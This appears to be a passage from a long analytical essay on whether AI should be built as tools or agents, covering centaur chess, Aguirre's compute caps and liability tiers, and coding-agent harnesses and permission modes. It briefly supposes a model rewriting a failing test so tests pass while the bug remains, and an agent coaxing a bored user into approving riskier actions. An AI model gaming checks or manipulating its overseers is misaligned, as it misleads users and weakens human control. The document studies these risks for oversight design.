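A human reviewer may also stay in place but contribute very little. Gwern argues that people who supervise a good system lose the skill to correct it, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation, and eventually cause more errors than they catch. Gwern sees signs that work pressure is turning human operators in the American drone programme into rubber stamps. An official inspecting such a system might call it a tool because a person approves every action.

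### Human and computer chess teams

Chess offers the longest record of how human partners fare as software improves. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in the first match of "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer but makes the final decision. For a time, such partnerships, later called "centaurs", were stronger than people or computers alone. Kasparov described a 2005 online tournament in an essay excerpted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who were skilled at directing the machines to look deeply into the right positions.

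The advantage did not last. Gwern dates the change to about 2007, when teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as a misplaced mouse click. Humans came to contribute mostly by preparing openings. At a 2017 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, a chess program finished first and the best centaur came third. That year, Kasparov still said a centaur with the right operator could beat the top computers.

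In correspondence chess, players can use any software and spend days on a move. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from what must have been an opponent's clerical error, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games in the event produced one ordinary win.

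In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that he used to win by finding strong moves that chess programs missed. He now thinks the main remaining hope for a human is slow manoeuvring in a locked position, where a plan may extend further than the software can calculate. He tried this in the world final, but his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves. Centaur players also used to decide which program to trust when several disagreed, but Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that software now makes that choice.

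The history of correspondence chess supports only part of the economic argument, though it is often told as if it confirmed the whole. Amdahl's law explains little of what happened, because players had days for each move and human slowness wasn't a bottleneck. The human partner stopped mattering because the software's moves became too good to improve, which supports the narrower prediction that human *advice* loses its value as AI improves. The case for tool AI depends at least as much on human *approval*, which is worth having when a person might refuse to do something harmful. A chess player has no such role, since a bad move hurts nobody and everyone agrees on what winning means.

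### Learning by acting

Gwern's third and most ambitious argument is that agents will outperform tools even at answering questions, because a system that can choose what to look at, compute and test will learn more from the same effort.

Suppose an engineer knows that a part fails somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the temperature to within one degree. Testing at random would take roughly a thousand attempts. Ten tests are enough if the engineer starts at 500 degrees and then keeps testing the middle of whichever half remains. In simple problems like this one, choosing each test based on earlier results, which computer scientists call active learning, cuts the number of tests from about 1/*ε* to about log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the permitted error as a fraction of the range.

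Gwern finds similar choices at every level of modern AI. Inside a neural network, attention mechanisms select which parts of the input to concentrate on, and some networks also control how long they keep computing. During training, software can pick the most useful examples to learn from. Other programs design the networks themselves. The outermost level consists of systems that act on their surroundings. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then played against itself and rose from professional to superhuman strength by exploring positions that its human examples had never included. For a robot arm, a large set of random movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system that only studied those recordings would have nothing to learn from.

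The evidence for these gains is good, but not all of them require autonomy in the sense that matters for safety. Every major chatbot uses attention, including those that can only answer questions, and a network takes no action in the world when it gives one word more weight than another. Gwern also defines a tool more narrowly than Karnofsky did, as a system that learns only from data that others supply, without reinforcement learning. AlphaGo doesn't meet that definition, but it explored inside simulated games, and its developers could have used the finished program purely to suggest moves to a person. Similarly, software could suggest which temperature to test next, and the engineer would have only ten tests to approve and run.

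Gwern replies that an algorithm and its surroundings form a series of layers with no firm boundary between them, and that a system can do more with each further layer it controls. This is plausible for work that requires millions of quick experiments on the real world, where asking permission for each one would be impractical. For much other work, letting a system learn by trial and error in a simulation and then restricting its use would keep most of the benefit. This would still carry risk, because training that rewards results is also what makes the hidden-agent argument worrying.

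### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. Let *T* be the set of all systems that only report, and *A* the set of all systems that may report or act. An agent can decline to act, so every tool also counts as an agent that happens never to use its freedom, and *T* lies inside *A*. If *V* measures performance, the best system in the larger set cannot be worse than the best in the smaller one:

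best *V* in *A* ≥ best *V* in *T*

Gwern states two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn not to act where action doesn't help, and it must operate long enough to gain more from exploring than it loses. The first condition is a substantial one, because the inequality compares the best possible systems, but a developer gets only the system that training finds. A larger set contains more bad systems as well as more good ones. *A* may contain an agent that acts exactly when it should, but training may produce one that doesn't, whereas a tool cannot take the wrong action because it cannot act.

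The proof also leaves open what *V* includes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns a company $10 more per job than a tool does, but one job in a thousand goes wrong and costs $20,000. Accidents then cost an average of $20 per job, so switching to the agent loses the company an average of $10 per job. The agent still looks better if *V* measures only performance on the task. Once *V* includes accidents, the inequality holds for a perfectly restrained agent but may not hold for the one the company can buy. If the harm falls on people outside the company, the company may not count it at all.

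### Whether the better design wins

Buyers will not necessarily choose an agent that is at least as capable as a tool, because they also care about price, reliability and who is liable when something goes wrong. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, as Gwern summarises it, Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. Whether they do depends partly on how companies use AI in practice, which a proof about sets cannot establish.

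Law can also keep a person in a role when the economics favor automating it. Gwern notes that human error now causes most airline accidents and questions whether human pilots make flying safer on balance. Airlines still put two pilots in large airliners because regulators require it. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but adds that the pressure to adopt them will always exist. When the reading group discussed Bostrom's chapter, one participant asked whether any solution was better than a treaty against moving from tools to agents. Another replied that such a measure might be needed for only ten years or so, which would make constant pressure easier to withstand.

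Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, goes further than Gwern in *The future of AI is already written*, which compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley and holds that banning a technology only delays it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. In *Stop calling it inevitable*, the business writer Faisal Hoque concedes that there is "genuine economic gravity" towards automation, but observes that people write the tax codes, procurement standards and regulations that help determine what is profitable. Even a delay can be valuable if researchers use the time to make agents safer. The economic argument gives much more support to a forecast of what companies will do if nobody intervenes than to the claim that intervention is futile. To work, though, a rule would need to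 hold across competing companies and countries.

In *What is Anthropic*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter doubted that tools and agents form a dichotomy, because "an agent is a tool of its principal", meaning the person or organisation it works for. On this view, an autonomous system could remain entirely obedient. The economic argument and the argument about learning are consistent with this, since they explain only why people would give AI more freedom to act. Whether an agent would use that freedom against its principal depends on its goals.

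## The view that only the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence should be ruled out

A ban on all AI agents will be hard to enforce if companies keep giving AI more freedom to act. It would also forbid self-driving cars and bots that bid in auctions, which pose little danger to civilization. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, instead proposes to permit agents, general-purpose AI and systems that beat every human at a particular task, and to "close the gates" only to systems that are all three at once.

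Aguirre uses "AGI" to mean autonomous general intelligence, which combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He defines intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. A full AGI matches or exceeds the most capable people in each trait. No individual meets this standard, because it covers essentially every kind of mental work. Aguirre suggests picturing the ten most competent people one knows of combined into a single tireless worker who costs less than the minimum wage.

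The reason to rule out only the combination is that a system missing any one of the traits leaves people with some protection. A narrow system such as a chess program may make surprising moves, but people know it will only play chess. If a system is passive, a person still decides what to do. If it is weak, people can catch its mistakes and outperform it. A full AGI removes all of these protections and could also design its own successor. Aguirre expects this to lead to superintelligence, which he thinks nobody could control. He compares the people in charge to a chief executive whose whole staff works a hundred times faster. The comparison depends only on the staff's speed, so it would apply even to a well-behaved system.

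### A tool that may be general

Aguirre's essay includes a table of AI types, which runs roughly as follows.

| Type | What it does | Aguirre's examples in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One task or a family of tasks | Chess programs; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| Tool AI | Supports human decisions by combining narrow AI and human-competitive general-purpose AI with guaranteed control | Advanced coding assistants, research tools, competent but narrow and controllable agents |
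| General-purpose AI | Adapts to tasks that nobody trained it for | GPT-4, Claude |
| Human-competitive general-purpose AI ("weak" AGI) | Performs at the average human level, sometimes above it | OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive general-purpose AI ("partial" AGI) | Does most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with a harness, in mathematics, programming and some sciences |
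| Full AGI | Does roughly all human intellectual work at or beyond expert level, autonomously | None |
| Superintelligence | Far surpasses the combined expertise of humanity | None |

These types overlap. "Tool AI" describes how much control people have, whereas most of the other rows describe ability, so one system can belong in several rows. Aguirre's tool AI includes human-competitive general-purpose AI, which the same table labels a weak form of AGI, so in his scheme a system can be both. He contrasts tools only with *full* AGI, and a slogan that omits "full" makes his proposal sound much more restrictive than it is.

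Aguirre would also let developers combine components into a more general system. Like Drexler's services, the components would do limited jobs and pass on their results in a form people can follow. No single component would come close to AGI, although the whole might be very general and very capable.

Aguirre considers any of these systems a tool if it is under control. He wants people to be closely involved in what the system does and to make the key decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, he wants its developers to guarantee limits on its actions. They would have to state the probability of a failure and give a reason to believe that number, as engineers already do in other fields where failures kill people. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025, programmers could write such proofs only for short programs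 and simple properties. Aguirre hoped that AI would soon help them do it for complex software and perhaps for neural networks.

This kind of control doesn't make a tool harmless. Aguirre says that a tool isn't *inherently* unsafe, and contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger. He expects tool AI to bring scams, manipulation and large job losses, and answers "a clear…maybe" to whether society can manage these. He also suggests that an expert system for virology should face stricter oversight than usual, even if it is narrow and passive. This exception shows that the three traits are a much better guide to whether people could lose control of a system than to what a malicious person could do with it.

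### Caps, liability and tiers

Aguirre's policy has four parts: reporting of computation, caps on computation, liability and tiered regulation.

Training and running a neural network takes many arithmetic operations, called FLOP. Aguirre proposed that companies be required to report any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. They would not be allowed to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in total, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running a system. The first cap is about 50 times the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and no developer had reached it when Aguirre proposed it.

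He estimates that a language model needs roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks, so under the cap of 10²⁰ a simple chatbot could run at least ten thousand times faster than that. But he also estimates that o3, which reasons at length before it answers, probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a test of abstract problem-solving. A competent person needs perhaps 10 to 100 seconds for such a puzzle, so matching that person's speed would take about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the same as the cap. With the methods of early 2025, the rule would therefore have allowed simple tasks to run very fast but limited the most laborious reasoning to about human speed.

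The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that a limit on computation, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption, so for that he relies on liability. Developers of a system with all three traits would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm it did even if nobody could show they had been careless. Courts already treat explosives this way. Liability would also be "joint and several", so every company involved would be answerable for the harm and they would have to divide the bill among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could order dangerous work to stop.

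Developers could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through "safe harbours" by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the computation allowed by the caps. This would give companies a reason to leave out at least one of the three traits to avoid ruinous lawsuits. It would also counter the commercial pressure to turn tools into agents, because companies would have to weigh the extra profit from autonomy against the cost of insuring it.

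Regulation would follow more slowly, in five tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus controllability, a permanent off-switch and resistance to misuse |
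| 4 | Over either cap on computation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited in the same way |

Only the last tier, the "gate" to superintelligence, is a prohibition, and computation alone triggers it. The "gate" to AGI is a very heavy burden of proof, so a company could legally build a system with all three traits if it convinced the regulator that the system was safe. Aguirre expects, and hopes, that companies will not try until they can make such a system trustworthy.

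### A coalition with a looser demand

In 2026 a large group took up part of the idea in Aguirre's essay. The Future of Life Institute's text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dates from a January meeting in New Orleans. Its signatories agree with "the spirit" of about 33 principles rather than with a draft law. Besides Bengio and Bannon, supporters include Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders signed as organisations.

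Many of the principles have little to do with the three traits. They would, for example, protect children from chatbots that cultivate emotional attachment, deny AI legal personhood, and stop companies from blaming their software for harm. Others, such as those requiring a working off-switch for powerful systems, legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm, are close to Aguirre's policy. But the principles never mention AGI or generality, and they would allow a general system at expert level if people could control it.

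This vagueness probably helped the coalition to grow. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote that some provisions on liability would need to be elaborated before they could become policy. A poll of 1,004 likely American voters, published alongside the Declaration, found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. This suggests that voters would support a cap, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept strict liability for the agents they might want to use at work.

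Aguirre expanded on the details in May in an essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. A launch message reposted by Donline (2026), a computer consultancy that signed the Declaration, lists four parts: a framework linking autonomy to responsibility, oversight that increases with capability and risk, control of computation, and a description of competitive tool AI. The first part is meant to give companies market incentives to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the series, Aguirre argues for "purpose-built" tools and also proposes limits on access and guardrails outside the model. The proposals are much the same as in 2025, but the emphasis has moved somewhat from stopping one kind of system to stopping several races to replace people, including races for their attention and emotional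 attachment.

Others use "tool AI" more narrowly. One of the two desirable futures in the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* relies on tools that are often narrow in scope and that avoid "too much general or agentic intelligence". Aguirre contributed to this scenario, but his own definition allows much more generality and agency. The scenario explores whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits that people expect from AGI. According to a passage quoted in the comments on the institute's launch post, nearly every expert interviewed preferred this future "at least for the near term". A project member explained that people mostly saw it as an interim solution that would keep AGI available for later, and that they might have reacted differently to a permanent one. The commenter who quoted the passage had found only one vote out of 39 for banning AI agents in a survey on the Effective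 Altruism Forum. Neither group is a representative sample, but the contrast suggests that support for tool AI depends heavily on how long the restriction would last and on whether people think of it as building tools or banning other kinds of AI.

### Who measures the traits

All three traits are matters of degree, so each needs a threshold, and Aguirre gives a test for each. A system is strong in autonomy if it can, or could easily be made to, carry out tasks of many steps or complex actions with real consequences without significant human oversight. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

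On these tests, a self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, AlphaFold only in intelligence and GPT-4 only in generality, so all three fall into tier 1. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without knowing the rules in advance, is strong in both generality and intelligence, so it falls into tier 2. Few people would consider a game-playing program more dangerous than GPT-4, which suggests that counting traits is too crude unless regulators also look at what the system is for.

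The thresholds are also lower than full AGI. A leading language model of 2026 with a coding harness is plainly general, matches experts in many fields and can work through long tasks on its own. A regulator could reasonably put it in tier 3, even though it falls short of the best human experts at some work. Aguirre might welcome the safety margin, but the proposal would then require extraordinary proof from products already in wide use.

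He deals with the problem of measurement by separating what the law prohibits from what it manages. The prohibition needs a precise definition, so he bases it on computation, which officials can count. Everything else can have grey areas if competent institutions oversee it. Consortia of companies, working with non-profits and government agencies, would define the terms. Each developer would write a safety case for its own system, and an agency or an accredited auditor would decide whether to accept it.

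The strongest part of this answer is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody can tell whether a system is passive, it gets no safe harbour, so the uncertainty counts against the company. Courts and regulators routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care". The answer is weaker on who writes the standards. Companies that help to define "narrow" and "passive" have a strong incentive to define them generously, and the Declaration warns against letting AI companies have undue influence over their own rules.

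Independent measurement might help, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates" issued by a third party. But these certificates would grade an agent by how its developers have set it up, whereas Aguirre's test depends on how autonomous the system could easily become. A regulator would need to choose between the two measures, because the same chatbot could pass one and fail the other.

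### Adding a harness later

Adding a harness is the obvious way to turn a permitted system into a prohibited one. A company could train a highly intelligent, general but passive model, register it as a tool, and leave its customers to add the harness that makes it autonomous. Aguirre anticipated this, noting that "LLMs can be made agents via wrappers" (a wrapper is much the same thing as a harness).

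His rules block the simple version of the trick. A system qualifies as passive only if it has very limited ability to act alone "even under modest modification". Regulators should assume that users of widely released models will remove any safeguard that can be removed. Joint and several liability would also make it harder for the developer and the company that adds the harness to blame each other.

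These rules are good, but adding a harness to a capable language model is a modest modification by almost any standard. A general model at expert level would therefore rarely qualify as passive, even if its developer offered it only as a chatbot. Aguirre does not fully confront this consequence, and lists "smart and general passive 'oracles'" among the useful systems that people should keep building. For language models, the three traits nearly reduce to two, because almost any model that is both general and highly intelligent would count as autonomous under the test.

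A model can also cross the line without any new software. Aguirre points out that a task of 20 steps takes about 97% reliability at each step just to succeed half the time. If every step must go right and each has the same chance *p* of doing so, the chance of finishing is *p*²⁰. That gives:

- 12% when each step is 90% reliable
- 54% when each step is 97% reliable
- 90% when each step is 99.5% reliable

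The harness is the same in all three cases, but a better model turns an agent that usually fails into one that people can leave to work unsupervised. Aguirre acknowledges that greatly increasing one trait tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

He suggests two ways to build one. Developers could train "myopic" models that are poor at planning ahead, or oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do. Both would make a harness less useful, but they would also make the model worse at ordinary work such as planning a project. He gives no evidence that either would survive further training by someone else. A more practical safeguard is to keep the model on the developer's own computers. The developer can then refuse to run suspicious commands and cut off customers who misuse the model, which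 is impossible once anyone can download it. This protects against misuse by customers but not by the developer, so the proposal still depends mainly on the liability rules.

### What a cap on computation measures

Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A cap on computation is a poor measure of the three traits because it measures neither autonomy nor generality. A narrow model for predicting the weather could hit the cap if it used enough computation, while a small, competent agent could stay far below it. The cap's advantage is that officials can check it without agreeing on what intelligence is.

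The accounting rules cover more than the computation used to train a model directly. If a company uses a large model to teach a smaller one, a common technique called distillation, the smaller model's total includes the computation that went into the larger one. The same rule applies to data written by other models. Earlier computation is left out only where a person has significantly changed the input. This exception is a possible loophole, because a company might pay people to edit machine-written data just enough to reset the count.

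Falling costs are a bigger problem. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same rate held for the most capable AI, a cap meant to hold ability constant would have to shrink with each year *t*:

cap after *t* years = 10²⁷ / 2.5^*t*

After five years the cap would have to be about 10²⁵ FLOP, half the compute used to train GPT-4. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead, the cap would have to fall to that level in two years. Aguirre accepts that even at the slower rate, a fixed limit "would not be a useful one for very long". He says an international agency could lower the limit and might eventually have to replace it with rules based on capability or risk.

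The cap is attractive because it is fairly easy to enforce at first, when only a few companies own enough specialised chips to matter. Lowering it as chips improve would gradually remove that advantage, because the rules would reach smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single processors of the kind that ordinary customers buy. Aguirre also admits this. His best defence is that a cap gives governments time to set up institutions that measure the traits themselves. That is a reasonable case for a temporary cap, provided that governments use the time.

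### If one country declines

Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House argue that the Future of Life Institute's efforts will slow innovation and cede ground to China (Dawn, 2026). Aguirre agrees that a purely local ban on superintelligence would fail, because developers could move elsewhere.

He proposes starting with a conditional pause. The American government would ask companies not to exceed the training cap if they are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. It would also tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to follow. The United States, China and other countries able to make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would get technical help, and countries that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips.

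Control over hardware gives these threats some force. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority of those chips. Aguirre also proposes that manufacturers build controls into each chip so that it runs only while it keeps receiving permission. Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres. A small country that imports its chips would find all this very hard to evade.

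A great power that can make its own chips is harder to stop. Aguirre concedes that the record of preventing major powers from developing technologies they badly want "isn't great", and his answer depends on China and the United States each deciding independently that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. He argues that they have a selfish reason to do so, because a government that lost control of its AI would lose control of its country. He notes that nobody had to force armies to refrain from breeding genetically engineered soldiers.

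The argument from self-interest is sound if leaders share his view that nobody could control superintelligence. A leader who thinks there is a fair chance of controlling it may instead see a decisive military advantage, and has little to gain from the treaty. The conditional pause protects the United States from being the only country to stop, but a single determined rival could end it. Liability and tiered oversight depend less on other countries' cooperation, because a country can impose them on any company that wants to sell to its citizens, wherever the company trains its models, and can start before anyone has signed a treaty.

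## The view that tool and agent are two uses of one system

Aguirre's rules would treat most strong chatbots as potential agents because a customer can so easily add a harness. Some engineers and researchers go further and conclude that "tool" and "agent" describe what people have done with a model rather than what kind of model it is. The same trained model can answer a student's questions in one place and run a company's software in another, much as a diesel engine can drive a truck or a generator.

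This is the most direct argument that the dichotomy is false. It depends only on how engineers build agents now, not on an agreed definition of AGI or a forecast about competition.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. Its harness calls a language model over and over:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. This contains general instructions, a list of actions that the model may request, a description of the computer it is working on, and the user's request.
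2. The model reads the prompt and produces text, which is either a message for the user or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder.
3. If the text requests an action, the harness carries it out.
4. The harness adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends everything back to the model.
5. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which may report that the job is done or ask a question.

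A single job may involve hundreds of actions. The model retains nothing between calls, so Codex sends it the whole conversation each time. The agent's memory of the job is mostly this growing record, which the harness keeps. When the record gets too long for the model to read, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to a rival coding agent, warns that instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way.

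The loop closely resembles Tallinn's "master" program. Tallinn offered it as a warning, and companies now sell it as a product.

### One bug in three settings

Suppose a hotel's website charges guests for one night too many, and an engineer gives the problem to a language model.

In the first setting, the engineer pastes the code into a chat window. The model replies that the code counts both the arrival and departure days, and suggests a corrected line. The engineer decides whether this is right, changes the file and runs the tests.

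In another setting, the harness applies an edit only after the engineer approves it. The model requests a test run, reads the error message, finds the faulty file and proposes an edit, which the harness displays. If the engineer accepts it and a different test then fails, the model receives that result and proposes another edit.

The engineer can also let the harness carry out every request without asking, and go to lunch. An hour later, the screen shows a message that the model has found the bug and changed three files, and that all the tests pass.

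| | Explains the fix | Edits with approval | Works unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can find out | Only what the engineer pastes in | Test results and the contents of files | Test results and the contents of files |
| Who changes the files | The engineer | The harness, once the engineer agrees | The harness |
| When the engineer can catch a mistake | Before anything changes | Before each change | Mostly afterwards |

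The model is the same in each case, with the same programming knowledge and the same flaws. Suppose it sometimes responds to a failing test by rewriting the test to expect the extra night. In the chat window, this is an odd suggestion that the engineer can ignore. When edits need approval, it is a change to the wrong file, which the engineer will probably refuse if still reading carefully. When the model runs unattended, it correctly reports that all the tests pass, but guests are still charged for a night they didn't stay.

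The setting also affects how well the model does the job. In the chat window it cannot check whether its correction worked, whereas with a harness it can run the tests and try again. Removing the harness makes the system safer but worse at fixing bugs, which is one reason customers want the harness.

Anthropic sells roughly these three settings in one product, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, "plan" mode proposes changes without making them, "manual" mode asks before most actions, and "auto" mode has a second model review actions in place of the user. The second model blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for or that seem to come from hostile instructions hidden in a file. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. Plan mode isn't completely passive, since the model can read files and run commands to explore, much as Karnofsky allowed his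 tool to run pre-approved searches.

Users can switch modes in the middle of a job by pressing two keys. When the program asks for approval of a command, it may also offer a single option that approves the command and switches to auto mode. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) noted that Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. Recent versions instead start in auto mode when people use the program interactively in a terminal. The program displays a notice about this, but a user who never chose a mode has still gone from approving each step to approving hardly any because of a software update.

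Some of these limits are firmer than others. Codex's prompt tells the model which folders it may change and when to ask permission, but the model may fail to follow these instructions. Codex also runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer whose limits apply regardless of what the model writes. But Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and that other software a customer connects must enforce its own limits. An inspector would have to read both the prompt and the code that enforces the permissions to find out whether a system is a tool in practice.

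### Grading the role left to the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. They sketch how one model, with the same tools and computer, would behave at each of five levels when given the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
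|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the tasks | Edits the agent's work or takes over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the research, asking for advice along the way | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
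| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, stopping for passwords or consequential actions | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, including finding a way around obstacles | Can only switch it off |

These sketches are not experiments, but they illustrate how a developer can choose the level without changing the model. Some evidence also comes from the use of Claude Code, where Anthropic found in February that the longest stretches of unattended work had lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that better models were not the only cause.

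In the hotel example, the chat window belongs at level 1. Unattended work is closest to level 4, because the engineer can still interrupt. Work in which the engineer approves every edit is harder to place, because the engineer is an approver in name, but Feng and colleagues would say that an agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, however capable it is.

They distinguish an agent's autonomy from what it has access to. A program that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and can do almost nothing. An agent with a browser, a terminal and passwords can do a great deal, even if it asks for advice at every step. A company could therefore make an agent safer by taking away some of its tools or by making it ask for advice more often, and a regulator should consider both access and autonomy.

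A high level of autonomy isn't always much more dangerous than the one below it. Several companies' safety policies treat the ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a sign of increased risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one click of approval to start earning money may be about as risky as one that needs none. They also worry that a badly behaved agent could exploit a bored user by gradually getting them to approve riskier actions.

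Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by giving an agent a set of tasks with no help, then increasing the user's involvement each round until the agent succeeds often enough. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This works for an agent that stops and waits for advice, but it would misjudge a bad agent that never asks for any. Such an agent would fail the early rounds and get a low grade for autonomy, though in real use it would carry on alone and do the work badly. The test partly measures ability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead scores the code that surrounds the model, without running the agent. That is cheaper and less risky, but Feng and colleagues object that code alone doesn't show how an agent and its user interact.

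### Advice as a kind of effect

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think autonomy and generality leave out too much, so in their profiles of AI systems they also grade two other properties from 0 to 5. One is goal complexity, which ranges from pursuing a single simple aim, through balancing many smaller ones, to generating new ones. AlphaGo scores 2 because it has one aim, although winning takes a complicated series of moves. The Waymo car scores 4 because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while navigating.

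The other property, efficacy, is how much a system can affect its surroundings. The grade also depends on whether the system acts in a simulation, on the physical world, or through people who read its output and decide what to do ("mediated"). AlphaGo scores 1 because it acts only inside a game. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools scores 3, and the car scores 4.

A system that can only observe scores 0, but one that advises people scores higher. At the top of the mediated column, a system that could reshape the world through the people it advises would score 4, the same as the car. This fits Yudkowsky and Armstrong's argument about planners whose words move people to act. Leaving the final step to a person lowers a system's efficacy by one grade in this scheme, but people's reliance on its advice can easily outweigh that.

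The scheme has no clear place for coding agents. An agent that deletes a database or transfers money acts without a person in between, but it doesn't touch a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with this by describing Claude as mostly mediated, with some power to act more directly. A separate category for software that acts on other software would be more useful, since the hotel engineer's choice of setting matters most there.

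### Tools inside agents inside tools

A narrow system can be one part of a general agent. An agent developing a drug might send a protein's sequence to AlphaFold, receive a prediction of the protein's shape, and use it to choose the next experiment. AlphaFold would still be narrow and passive. Whether the whole system is too depends on the program that decides when to call AlphaFold and how to use its prediction.

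An agent can also be another agent's tool. Feng and colleagues describe a person who uses a chatbot to ask a medical question, and the chatbot in turn uses a specialised medical agent, passing the question on to it. Claude Code similarly uses "subagents", further copies of a model that each work on part of a job. To the main agent, a subagent behaves like a tool, taking in a request and returning a summary, though it may have searched dozens of files and run commands of its own to produce that summary. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that using subagents makes the work harder for people to follow and steer, because it no longer forms a single visible thread.

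This creates a problem for the five levels. The user can be an AI under this scheme, so an agent that waits for instructions at every step would be at level 1 even if the instructions came from another program and no person was involved. That may be a sensible way to describe two programs cooperating, but somebody who wants tool AI wants a person to decide. A regulator would have to grade the entire chain of programs by how much a person is involved.

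Using one tool to run another does not make the first a tool for the second one's task. Dron's *Just a metatool?* gives the example of a computer, which may be a tool for running programs, one of which may be a tool for repairing a disk. The computer is still not a tool for repairing a disk. Similarly, a person who directs an agent closely may have little say in what its subagents do.

### Models as simulators

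Some writers argue that the wording of the prompt, like the harness, can determine whether a model acts as a tool or an agent, and that the model by itself is neither.

Janus (2022) argued in *Simulators* that base models, which are trained only to predict text, don't match any of the types of AI that earlier writers had debated. An oracle should give true answers, but a base model gives likely ones, which may be what a mistaken person would write. People can use a base model as a tool, but nobody trained it for any particular task. It can also write like an agent, but it doesn't stay the same agent. If the prompt describes a desperate smuggler, the model works out whom to bribe and how to get a visa, but it would just as readily continue a story about the customs officer, or one in which the smuggler gets caught.

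Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern how rocks and people move without having any of the people's plans. In this view, the model is a "simulator" and the smuggler is one of many characters it can simulate. The philosopher David Chalmers had similarly called GPT-3 an "engine" that could drive many agents.

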